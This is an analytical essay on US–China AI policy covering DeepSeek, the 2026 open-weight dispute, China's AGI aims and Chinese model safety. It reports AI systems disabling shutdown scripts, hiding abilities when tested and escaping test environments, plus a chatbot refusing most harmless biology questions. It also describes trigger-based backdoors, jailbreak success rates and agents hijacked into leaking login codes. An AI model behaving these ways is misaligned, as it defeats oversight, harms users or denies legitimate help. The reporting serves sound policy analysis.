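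Downloading a model protects least against deliberate sabotage. Developers can train a model to behave well until a certain phrase or date appears in its input, and then to write insecure code. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training can leave such a trigger in place. If the party compelled DeepSeek to plant one, the firm in Ohio would probably not find it.

Even so, the firm is safer with the download than with the app. DeepSeek could change the model behind the app overnight, or serve a different one to a single customer, and nobody outside would know. It can't change a file the firm has already downloaded. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same file, so a researcher who found the trigger would expose it for all of them and ruin DeepSeek's reputation. Tampering with the download is therefore riskier for DeepSeek, though still possible.

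The DHS order tells civilian agencies to remove both DeepSeek's own products and products that other companies have built on its models. Most of the dangers it lists, such as servers in China and the collection of personal data, concern only DeepSeek's own service. For the models themselves, the order says that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A government department might reasonably refuse to take that chance, but the argument for banning downloaded models rests on a possibility, unlike the argument against the app, which is based on where the data goes.

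### The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the question of state control widened from DeepSeek to all Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was free to download and came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Reports followed that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the ban as intended to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead.

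The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it on X. By early August it had 235 signatories, including Meta, Amazon and the Linux Foundation (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It said open models let many outsiders look for flaws and develop safeguards. It also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

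Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, since it sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using them would shield companies like his from competition, but would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most. The first was an authoritarian government having more powerful AI than America's. He said the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave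 only to its army and security services, which a ban on American businesses using Kimi would not affect. The second was the use of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which he said was unlikely to come from legitimate American companies.

He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that wide access would help attackers more, because a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

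Anthropic's earlier requests to Washington support Amodei's account, since they concerned chips, testing, security and distillation. But mandatory testing could still restrict Chinese models. If Moonshot refused to submit its next model, or the model failed, Washington would have to either ignore its own rule or stop American firms from using the model. Amodei partly recognised this problem when he wrote that testing would have to be global to work and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

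His post is less careful about state control. It says, without giving a source, that an authoritarian state backs the distillation operations. When three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation that September, they said only that it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than his.

OpenAI had moved further than Anthropic. In 2025 it wanted allied data centres to keep out risky Chinese models, and it warned of tampering. Sixteen months later it signed a letter saying that outsiders can examine open models and find their flaws, which is one of the better answers to that warning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". The warning and the letter are compatible, because a company can defend open weights in general and still distrust particular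 models.

Forlini doubted that either side's position had much to do with principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies like Replit, which build products on other firms' models, want cheap models. She suggested that OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models a company can offer. The administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market that June.

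The DHS order on DeepSeek and the industry's letter are both dated 24 July, but the public did not see the order until October. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the order did not apply to private companies or personal use. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) still expected it to influence software firms and cloud providers.

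## Whether China is trying to beat the United States to AGI

Beijing has said since 2017 that it wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI's submission mentions that date in the same sentence as AGI, implying that Beijing is trying to build AGI first. Specialists who read the same Chinese documents disagree about how seriously the state is pursuing AGI, and there is little evidence that it is trying to build it before the United States does.

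### Where the 2030 date comes from

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some of its technologies were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 Chinese AI was to reach "world-leading levels" in theory, technology and use, and the country was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion. It expected the technology to spread through manufacturing, public services, government and defence.

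OpenAI's phrase "determined to overtake us by 2030" is a fair paraphrase of China's goal of leading in AI. The three targets don't name the United States, but China cannot become the world's main centre for AI without passing whoever is ahead. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to seize the initiative. It also said it was following the requirements of the party's Central Committee, so OpenAI could reasonably attribute the goal to the party. Lehane's milder version, "determined to become the global leader by 2030", is closer to the original.

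But the State Council's targets for 2030 are about research, industry and the use of AI, not about reaching AGI first. The difference matters because a country can regain a lost lead in an industry, whereas people who fear losing a race to AGI usually think the winner would stay ahead for good.

In October, OpenAI (2025) repeated the claim in a submission to the White House science office. This time it cited China's goal to "lead the world on AI by 2030", in a sentence that doesn't mention AGI. It also said that China had built up its electricity supply in pursuit of that goal, adding 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 against America's 51. Those figures are a good reason to worry about American power supplies, but they are weak evidence of China's aims in AI, because its factories, cars and homes need electricity too.

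### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

OpenAI's earliest known claim of this kind in Washington was much more specific. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarises the magazine's account, Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Officials who looked into the claim found no evidence of such a project, and one told the magazine that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

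Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that this official concluded Altman had made it all up. The quoted words don't show that, since someone can use a rumour as a sales pitch without having invented it. Altman may have heard an inflated account of the State Council's plan, which came out the same year. The official is anonymous, and neither summary includes a reply from Altman or OpenAI. Still, American intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme, and they were better placed than almost anyone outside China to find one of that size.

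Landymore also reports that in 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed Greg Brockman's proposal to play governments, including China's and Russia's, against each other, perhaps by having them bid for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to give the company money. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. A company that believed Beijing was already running a crash programme to build AGI seems unlikely to have considered inviting the Chinese government to bid, though the idea was Brockman's and he may not have shared Altman's view of China.

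### The case that Beijing mainly wants applications

In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed guidance on "AI+", its programme for using AI across the economy. Yi-Ling Liu, writing in Transformer, calls the guidance China's most comprehensive AI strategy and points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. AI+ resembles the Internet+ programme of 2015, which promoted use of the web across the economy. The government's later list of AI+ projects includes balancing the power grid, breeding crops, tutoring pupils, helping doctors in local clinics and responding to disasters.

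Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Liu that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Governments that think of AI this way want a lot of it, but have no particular reason to expect one decisive breakthrough.

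Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He said they and most of China's AI industry were instead competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them, and build them into robots, cars and other machines.

The spending gap fits the same conclusion, but it reflects what Chinese companies can afford more than what anyone in China wants. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan himself says that export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese developers back. Beijing is encouraging efficient models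 and a domestic chip industry, but a government that badly wanted AGI and couldn't buy enough chips might do the same.

How the state uses the chips China already has is therefore better evidence. Liu reports no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a state would need to do to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models. China is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that it is meant to send work to idle data centres. Local governments had rushed to build these without checking whether anyone needed them. Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of chips constantly communicating with each other, so spare capacity scattered across provinces is poorly suited to it.

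Graham Webster of Stanford adds that Americans tell a "heroic narrative" about AGI, in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He doesn't see that story in most Chinese discussion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. If the leadership shared those doubts, it had little reason to race. But such doubts can fade quickly when models improve, and models have improved a great deal since then.

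### The line in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. An English translation published by WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce, describes the government as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which means roughly "explore development paths for general AI" and has no word for "actively". According to the post, AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

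Even the translation of "AGI" is in dispute. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, renders the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, as "general-purpose" AI, meaning AI with many uses, whereas American definitions usually refer to human-like intelligence. Chinese officials have used the term loosely. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a contest for new applications of 通用人工智能, which attracted more than 120 businesses. Human-like AI did not yet exist, so the organisers must have meant something like today's chatbots.

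In the Five-Year Plan, though, the term probably does mean something close to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the whole passage, in which the plan's next sentence promotes the general-purpose large models that companies already sell and uses a different term for them, 通用大模型. The planners would not need to "explore pathways" to a product that already exists and that they mention separately.

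It is less clear how much Chinese officials want AGI. In the same plan, they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and other key technologies, but they promise only to explore general AI. Costigan also points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials think AGI is worth pursuing over the longer term but don't want Chinese AI companies to focus on it exclusively.

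Costigan says the line about pathways is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but she overlooks a stronger one. The plan's list of frontier research projects includes a commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It appears under brain science, in a list that also covers nuclear fusion, a deep-sea space station and studies for a research base on the moon. So the Chinese state does pay for research towards general intelligence, as one of many long-term scientific projects.

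### The case that AGI is already a state goal

The most forceful argument on the other side comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published in autumn 2025. It traces China's interest in general intelligence to the 2017 plan, which lists general AI among its research topics. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to work on agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths" to general AI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI to the Politburo.

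This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state were funding AGI research well before the Five-Year Plan mentioned it. The evidence is much weaker for the foundation's larger claim that the AI+ guidance made AGI a national benchmark. The guidance promotes AI agents and large "foundation" models, which the foundation treats as forms of AGI or steps towards it. That standard is too broad, because it would count any government that encourages businesses to use chatbots as pursuing AGI. The foundation also cites a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the "Party-state" believes, which assumes that the company speaks for the government.

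CSET, the Georgetown research centre that helped shape Biden's chip policy, makes a more careful argument. It agrees that China is ahead of America in spreading AI through society, but says the state is pursuing AGI at the same time and has not played down that goal. China is backing several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI.

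If those scientists are right about how to reach AGI, the sceptics' case is somewhat weaker. A government that expected AGI to come from robots in factories wouldn't need American-sized data centres, and much of its work towards AGI would look like AI+. Almost any Chinese investment in robotics could then be part of a race to AGI or an ordinary effort to make better robots, and we couldn't tell which from the investment alone.

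CSET goes further in a report on AI development in Wuhan, saying that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. But sharing the goal isn't enough to make it a race, because a government can fund AGI research for decades, as many have funded fusion research, without caring much which country finishes first.

State funding for chips is the part of Chinese policy that looks most like a race to AGI, but losing access to foreign chips is reason enough for China to make its own. Chan calls the effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like", in the same testimony in which he says policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He also says the effort sped up sharply after two rounds of American controls, the first during Trump's first term and the second in 2022 and 2023. China has also created a $138 billion venture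 capital fund whose main targets include AI for robots. All this would help anyone in China who wanted to build AGI, but it would also help makers of phones, cars and missiles.

### What the companies want

Several of China's leading AI companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek aims to build it, and the heads of Alibaba and Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, have expressed the same ambition. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

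By 2026 some Chinese companies were talking about AI that improves itself, which Anthropic regards as the way a leader could gain a permanent lead. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as competing with American ones to build it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI as capable as a person without expecting it to transform the balance of power, though Wu is plainly an exception.

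The companies' ambitions deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show that the Chinese government shares them. OpenAI has aimed to build AGI since its early years, but in 2017 that wasn't evidence that the US government had the same goal. Chinese executives also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, since doing so helps attract investors and researchers in China, as it does in California.

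The Chinese state still has a lot of influence over how much progress the companies make. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that it does not direct firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips. It makes its preferred options cheaper instead. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips, and the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when agencies compare bids. A company could use that help to build AGI even if no official intended it to.

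Anthropic's argument depends less than OpenAI's on whether the ambition to reach AGI first belongs to a Chinese company or to the state. Anthropic fears a state takeover, and that fear applies as long as a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek might succeed.

### How opinion changed in 2026

American specialists often say that China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. In *How China Thinks About AI* (September 2026), Thompson wrote that several experts had long insisted on this, and asked a dozen specialists whether the two countries saw the technology the same way. Another essay in The Wire China, published after Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 came close to the American frontier, called this view a misconception based on reading too much into Beijing's enthusiasm for applications.

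The essay is right that a government can promote applications while its companies work at the frontier. But Moonshot's success in building a strong model isn't evidence of what the State Council wants. Critics of the race story have a stronger case when they say that China's government has not made AGI a national priority than when they say that China as a whole isn't interested in AGI.

Official writing has changed too. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, mainly as a threat to human control of AI. Ideas once associated with Silicon Valley have thus reached the party's most authoritative publications. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view, but it did not make superintelligence a national goal. In July 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported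 on an academic who argued that China must not lose the AI race and must overhaul the way it innovates. He was urging the government to change course, so his warning is poor evidence that it already had.

The public record supports OpenAI's claim that China wants to lead in AI, but not its suggestion that the Chinese state is racing the United States to AGI. That suggestion is somewhat more plausible at the end of 2026 than it was in March 2025, because the state now names general AI in its main planning document and more Chinese companies are trying to build it. But nobody has yet shown that China has an order, budget or deadline for reaching AGI before the United States.

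### What would show that Beijing had changed its aim

The clearest sign that China is trying to beat the United States to AGI would be an AGI target in the annual work report, with funding and a deadline. Vaguer language could also matter. A commenter on the forum post about the Five-Year Plan argued that provincial leaders' promotions often depend on how they carry out such plans, so even half a sentence about AGI may lead them to spend money on it. If that is right, there should be more provincial AGI programmes over the next year or two, and observers will be able to see whether they fund research or only relabel ordinary software as AGI.

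Computing power would be harder to disguise. The Five-Year Plan promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Building one would not prove that China is trying to reach AGI first, because thousands of businesses might share it. It would be much stronger evidence if the government gave most of the cluster to one laboratory, or made Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hand over chips for a single training run.

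Secrecy would be another sign that China is trying to beat the United States to AGI, because a government that thought the next model might decide the balance of power would hardly let a company post it online for Americans to download. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the July conference in Shanghai, says that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to stop releasing open models, and that Xi again praised open source. The export limits that Beijing proposed in October could change this openness. If officials used them to keep the best models in China, that would be the strongest evidence so far that they had begun to treat frontier AI as a strategic weapon, although they might also want to stop foreign competitors from copying Chinese work.

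Some of these tests could miss a secret programme, at least for a while. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a reason to keep checking. In a December 2025 interview quoted by ChinaTalk, he said China didn't seem especially "AGI-pilled", but that a country that came to the idea late would have to pay more to catch up and might do something dangerous.

China has too few advanced chips to meet demand from all its factories, hospitals and laboratories, and so far the government has mostly encouraged their use in the wider economy. The most telling evidence that it is prioritizing AGI would be a decision to take chips from businesses that were making money with them and give them to researchers who might produce AGI in several years. The government would then be giving up economic gains to reach AGI sooner.

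## Whether China neglects AI safety

American companies judge China's attitude to AI safety largely by which requests Chinese chatbots will answer. But those answers mostly show how a developer trained its model, and a government can worry about AI safety even if a company in its country is careless. How Chinese models behave, what Chinese labs disclose and what the Chinese state wants are separate questions with different answers.

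### The Cisco test that OpenAI cited

The blog post that OpenAI linked in March 2025 describes a test of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers it despite being trained to refuse. Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania randomly chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searches for wordings that get past a model's refusals. The program succeeded against DeepSeek's R1 on all 50 requests.

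OpenAI didn't mention how American models had done in the same test:

| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

Press coverage led with the two best scores, as in Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But R1 and Llama differed by only two requests out of 50, and GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, complied with 43. OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" help with harmful activities was therefore true compared with o1 or Claude, but barely true compared with Llama.

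The test doesn't support OpenAI's next claim, that this willingness reflects how the Chinese Communist Party views American intellectual property. By the same reasoning, Llama's score would show how the US government views intellectual property. The test may not have covered the subject. According to SecurityWeek, copyright violation is one of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, but Cisco's sample covered only six of them, and its post doesn't mention intellectual property. OpenAI's link also appears to be a citation for the words "privacy and security" in the previous sentence, in which case the claim about the party has no source.

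Cisco offered a more mundane explanation, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco sells security software for AI systems and used the post to recommend such products, so it had some reason to make the result sound alarming.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the federal standards institute NIST, published a much larger comparison, which NIST summarises in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

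CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as sorting email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In one test, the DeepSeek agents tried to send two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

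These results support the companies' case better than Cisco's do, because the gap is wide and the American models were current. But CAISI tested only one Chinese developer, so the 94% applies only to DeepSeek. The agency also works for an administration that wants American AI to win. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

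Independent testers have since found much the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly, but attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One attack was a jailbreak already posted online for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The refusals suggest that DeepSeek has some interest in safety, but a company that gave safety much priority would have fixed a publicly known vulnerability.

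American models can be vulnerable too. *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 closed American models against attackers who could keep trying over several messages. The attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 73% of sustained attacks. A success rate from one kind of attack, such as Cisco's 100% or CAISI's 94%, is therefore weaker evidence about how safe a model is than it seems.

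### Z.ai and Moonshot

Other Chinese developers have done better than DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) called the safeguard results "mixed". GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, refused most of the overtly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it never refused to develop working attacks on software when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

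In that assessment, CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, with extra filters, but ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This fairly measures what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it may understate how safe Z.ai's own service is. The same caveat doesn't apply to DeepSeek, because FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through the company's official service.

Moonshot's record changed several times in 2026. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April, which found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. *RefusalBench*, which compares how models handle biological research, found that a later version, K2.6, was one of nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous biology questions. But K2.6 also refused 91% of the harmless ones, so Moonshot seems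 to have made it refuse almost everything about biology without teaching it to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. British and American government testers examined it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot still released the weights within days.

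In October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, described the change as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The Next Web reported that it cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

This step was modest, since the new model remained much better at hacking than the old one, but it is unusually informative about Moonshot's attitude to safety. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, but knowledge the model never learned is harder to restore. Leaving out that knowledge also made the product worse at something security firms would pay for. Moonshot had commercial reasons to do it, since Washington had spent the summer considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly out of fear of cyberattacks.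 Even so, a lab that was entirely indifferent to safety would probably not have chosen this remedy.

### What the labs publish

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that "as of last year" only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In its text, Anthropic does not name the 13 labs or say who counted them. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published frontier risk evaluations with Concordia AI in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Those evaluations covered biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's claim that no lab had disclosed such tests can be right only if the count excluded this laboratory, perhaps because it is a research institute and not a company, or if the count ended before July.

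The figure is also more than a year old, and the evidence since then is mixed. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI's assessment noted that it reported results for coding but none for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. So a leading Chinese lab was still releasing a model near the frontier without the safety results Anthropic had in mind. But in its newsletters that autumn, Concordia AI mentioned a staged release of the next version, GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and work by DeepSeek on agents that cheat at their tasks. These are signs of more safety work, though they don't show that the labs publish more test results.

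A lab that publishes nothing may still have tested its models. In July 2025, CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT found high risks but left the names off most of the results. The ministry's researchers may therefore know a good deal about which Chinese models are unsafe, but customers and foreign governments don't, so they can't press the companies responsible to fix the faults.

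The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies on their overall safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first, while DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Anthropic's comparison between Chinese labs and "labs in the US" holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for every American developer.

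### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, three months before OpenAI's submission, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that CAICT had helped to organise. Singer (2025), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described a "surprising consensus" on safety among leading developers in both countries. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, some Chinese companies had also joined Western ones in promising to publish plans for managing severe risks.

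They gave up little by signing. AI Frontiers reported that by the summer of 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Organisers repeated the Chinese commitments that July, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign. Its absence is consistent with its test results, though a missing signature is only weak evidence.

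### The rules that Chinese companies must follow

China had more binding rules on AI than the US federal government did throughout this period. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Companies must also label AI-generated content and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that such requirements gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western firms on some measures. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies face few rules.

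However, most of these rules concern what a service shows to ordinary users, not whether a model could help make a weapon or escape human control. For example, China's rules on companion chatbots ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. But the regulator dropped draft requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. When China added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, it promised better risk monitoring but created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

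Beijing has relied on guidance for the most serious risks. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. In it, TC260 warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers noted that Alibaba, Huawei and China's most influential technical bodies had contributed to it, and thought it might become a foundation for later policy.

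TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is more concrete. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The last case closely resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face that summer. TC260 wants AI to remain under human control at all times and calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. The framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks.

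The framework is not binding, but parts of it may become more specific standards. In May 2026, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The same month, the internet regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions with the user. In November, 凤凰网 reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. The agency has only stated an intention, and the standards could still be weak or voluntary.

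### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

OpenAI could have known in March 2025 that Chinese officials publicly treated these risks as serious. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, along with the United States. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. A month later, Chinese institutions launched an AI safety association at the Paris summit. Lehane quoted Vice President Vance's speech at that summit in the first paragraph of OpenAI's submission, but did not mention what China had said or done there.

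The language has since become stronger. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The November Qiushi essay went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

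The Qiushi essay is better evidence than a speech for foreigners at Davos, because the party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials. An official who wants stricter testing can now quote the party in support. But the essay doesn't regulate anything, and it doesn't show how the leadership would choose if a safety rule threatened to delay a Chinese model.

Other evidence suggests that China would often choose the model over safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. When Amodei proposed slowing frontier development worldwide in September 2026, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive"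 to a pause shaped by American firms. Beijing has reason to suspect a proposal from a company that also wants to cut off its chip supply, so this doesn't prove that it dismisses the danger.

Chinese state media have been less willing to discuss the faults of Chinese models. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied to Anthropic's May paper by attacking the company's prices, hiring and motives. It did not mention the figures on jailbreaking and published evaluations.

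### How much of this is political control

A sceptic would say that much of what Beijing calls AI safety is censorship. The Chinese word 安全 means "safety" and "security", and officials use it for the party's hold on power as well as for protection from accidents. TC260's 2024 standard for applying the generative AI rules lists 31 risks in training data and answers, beginning with incitement to overthrow the state. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research showing that the country's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

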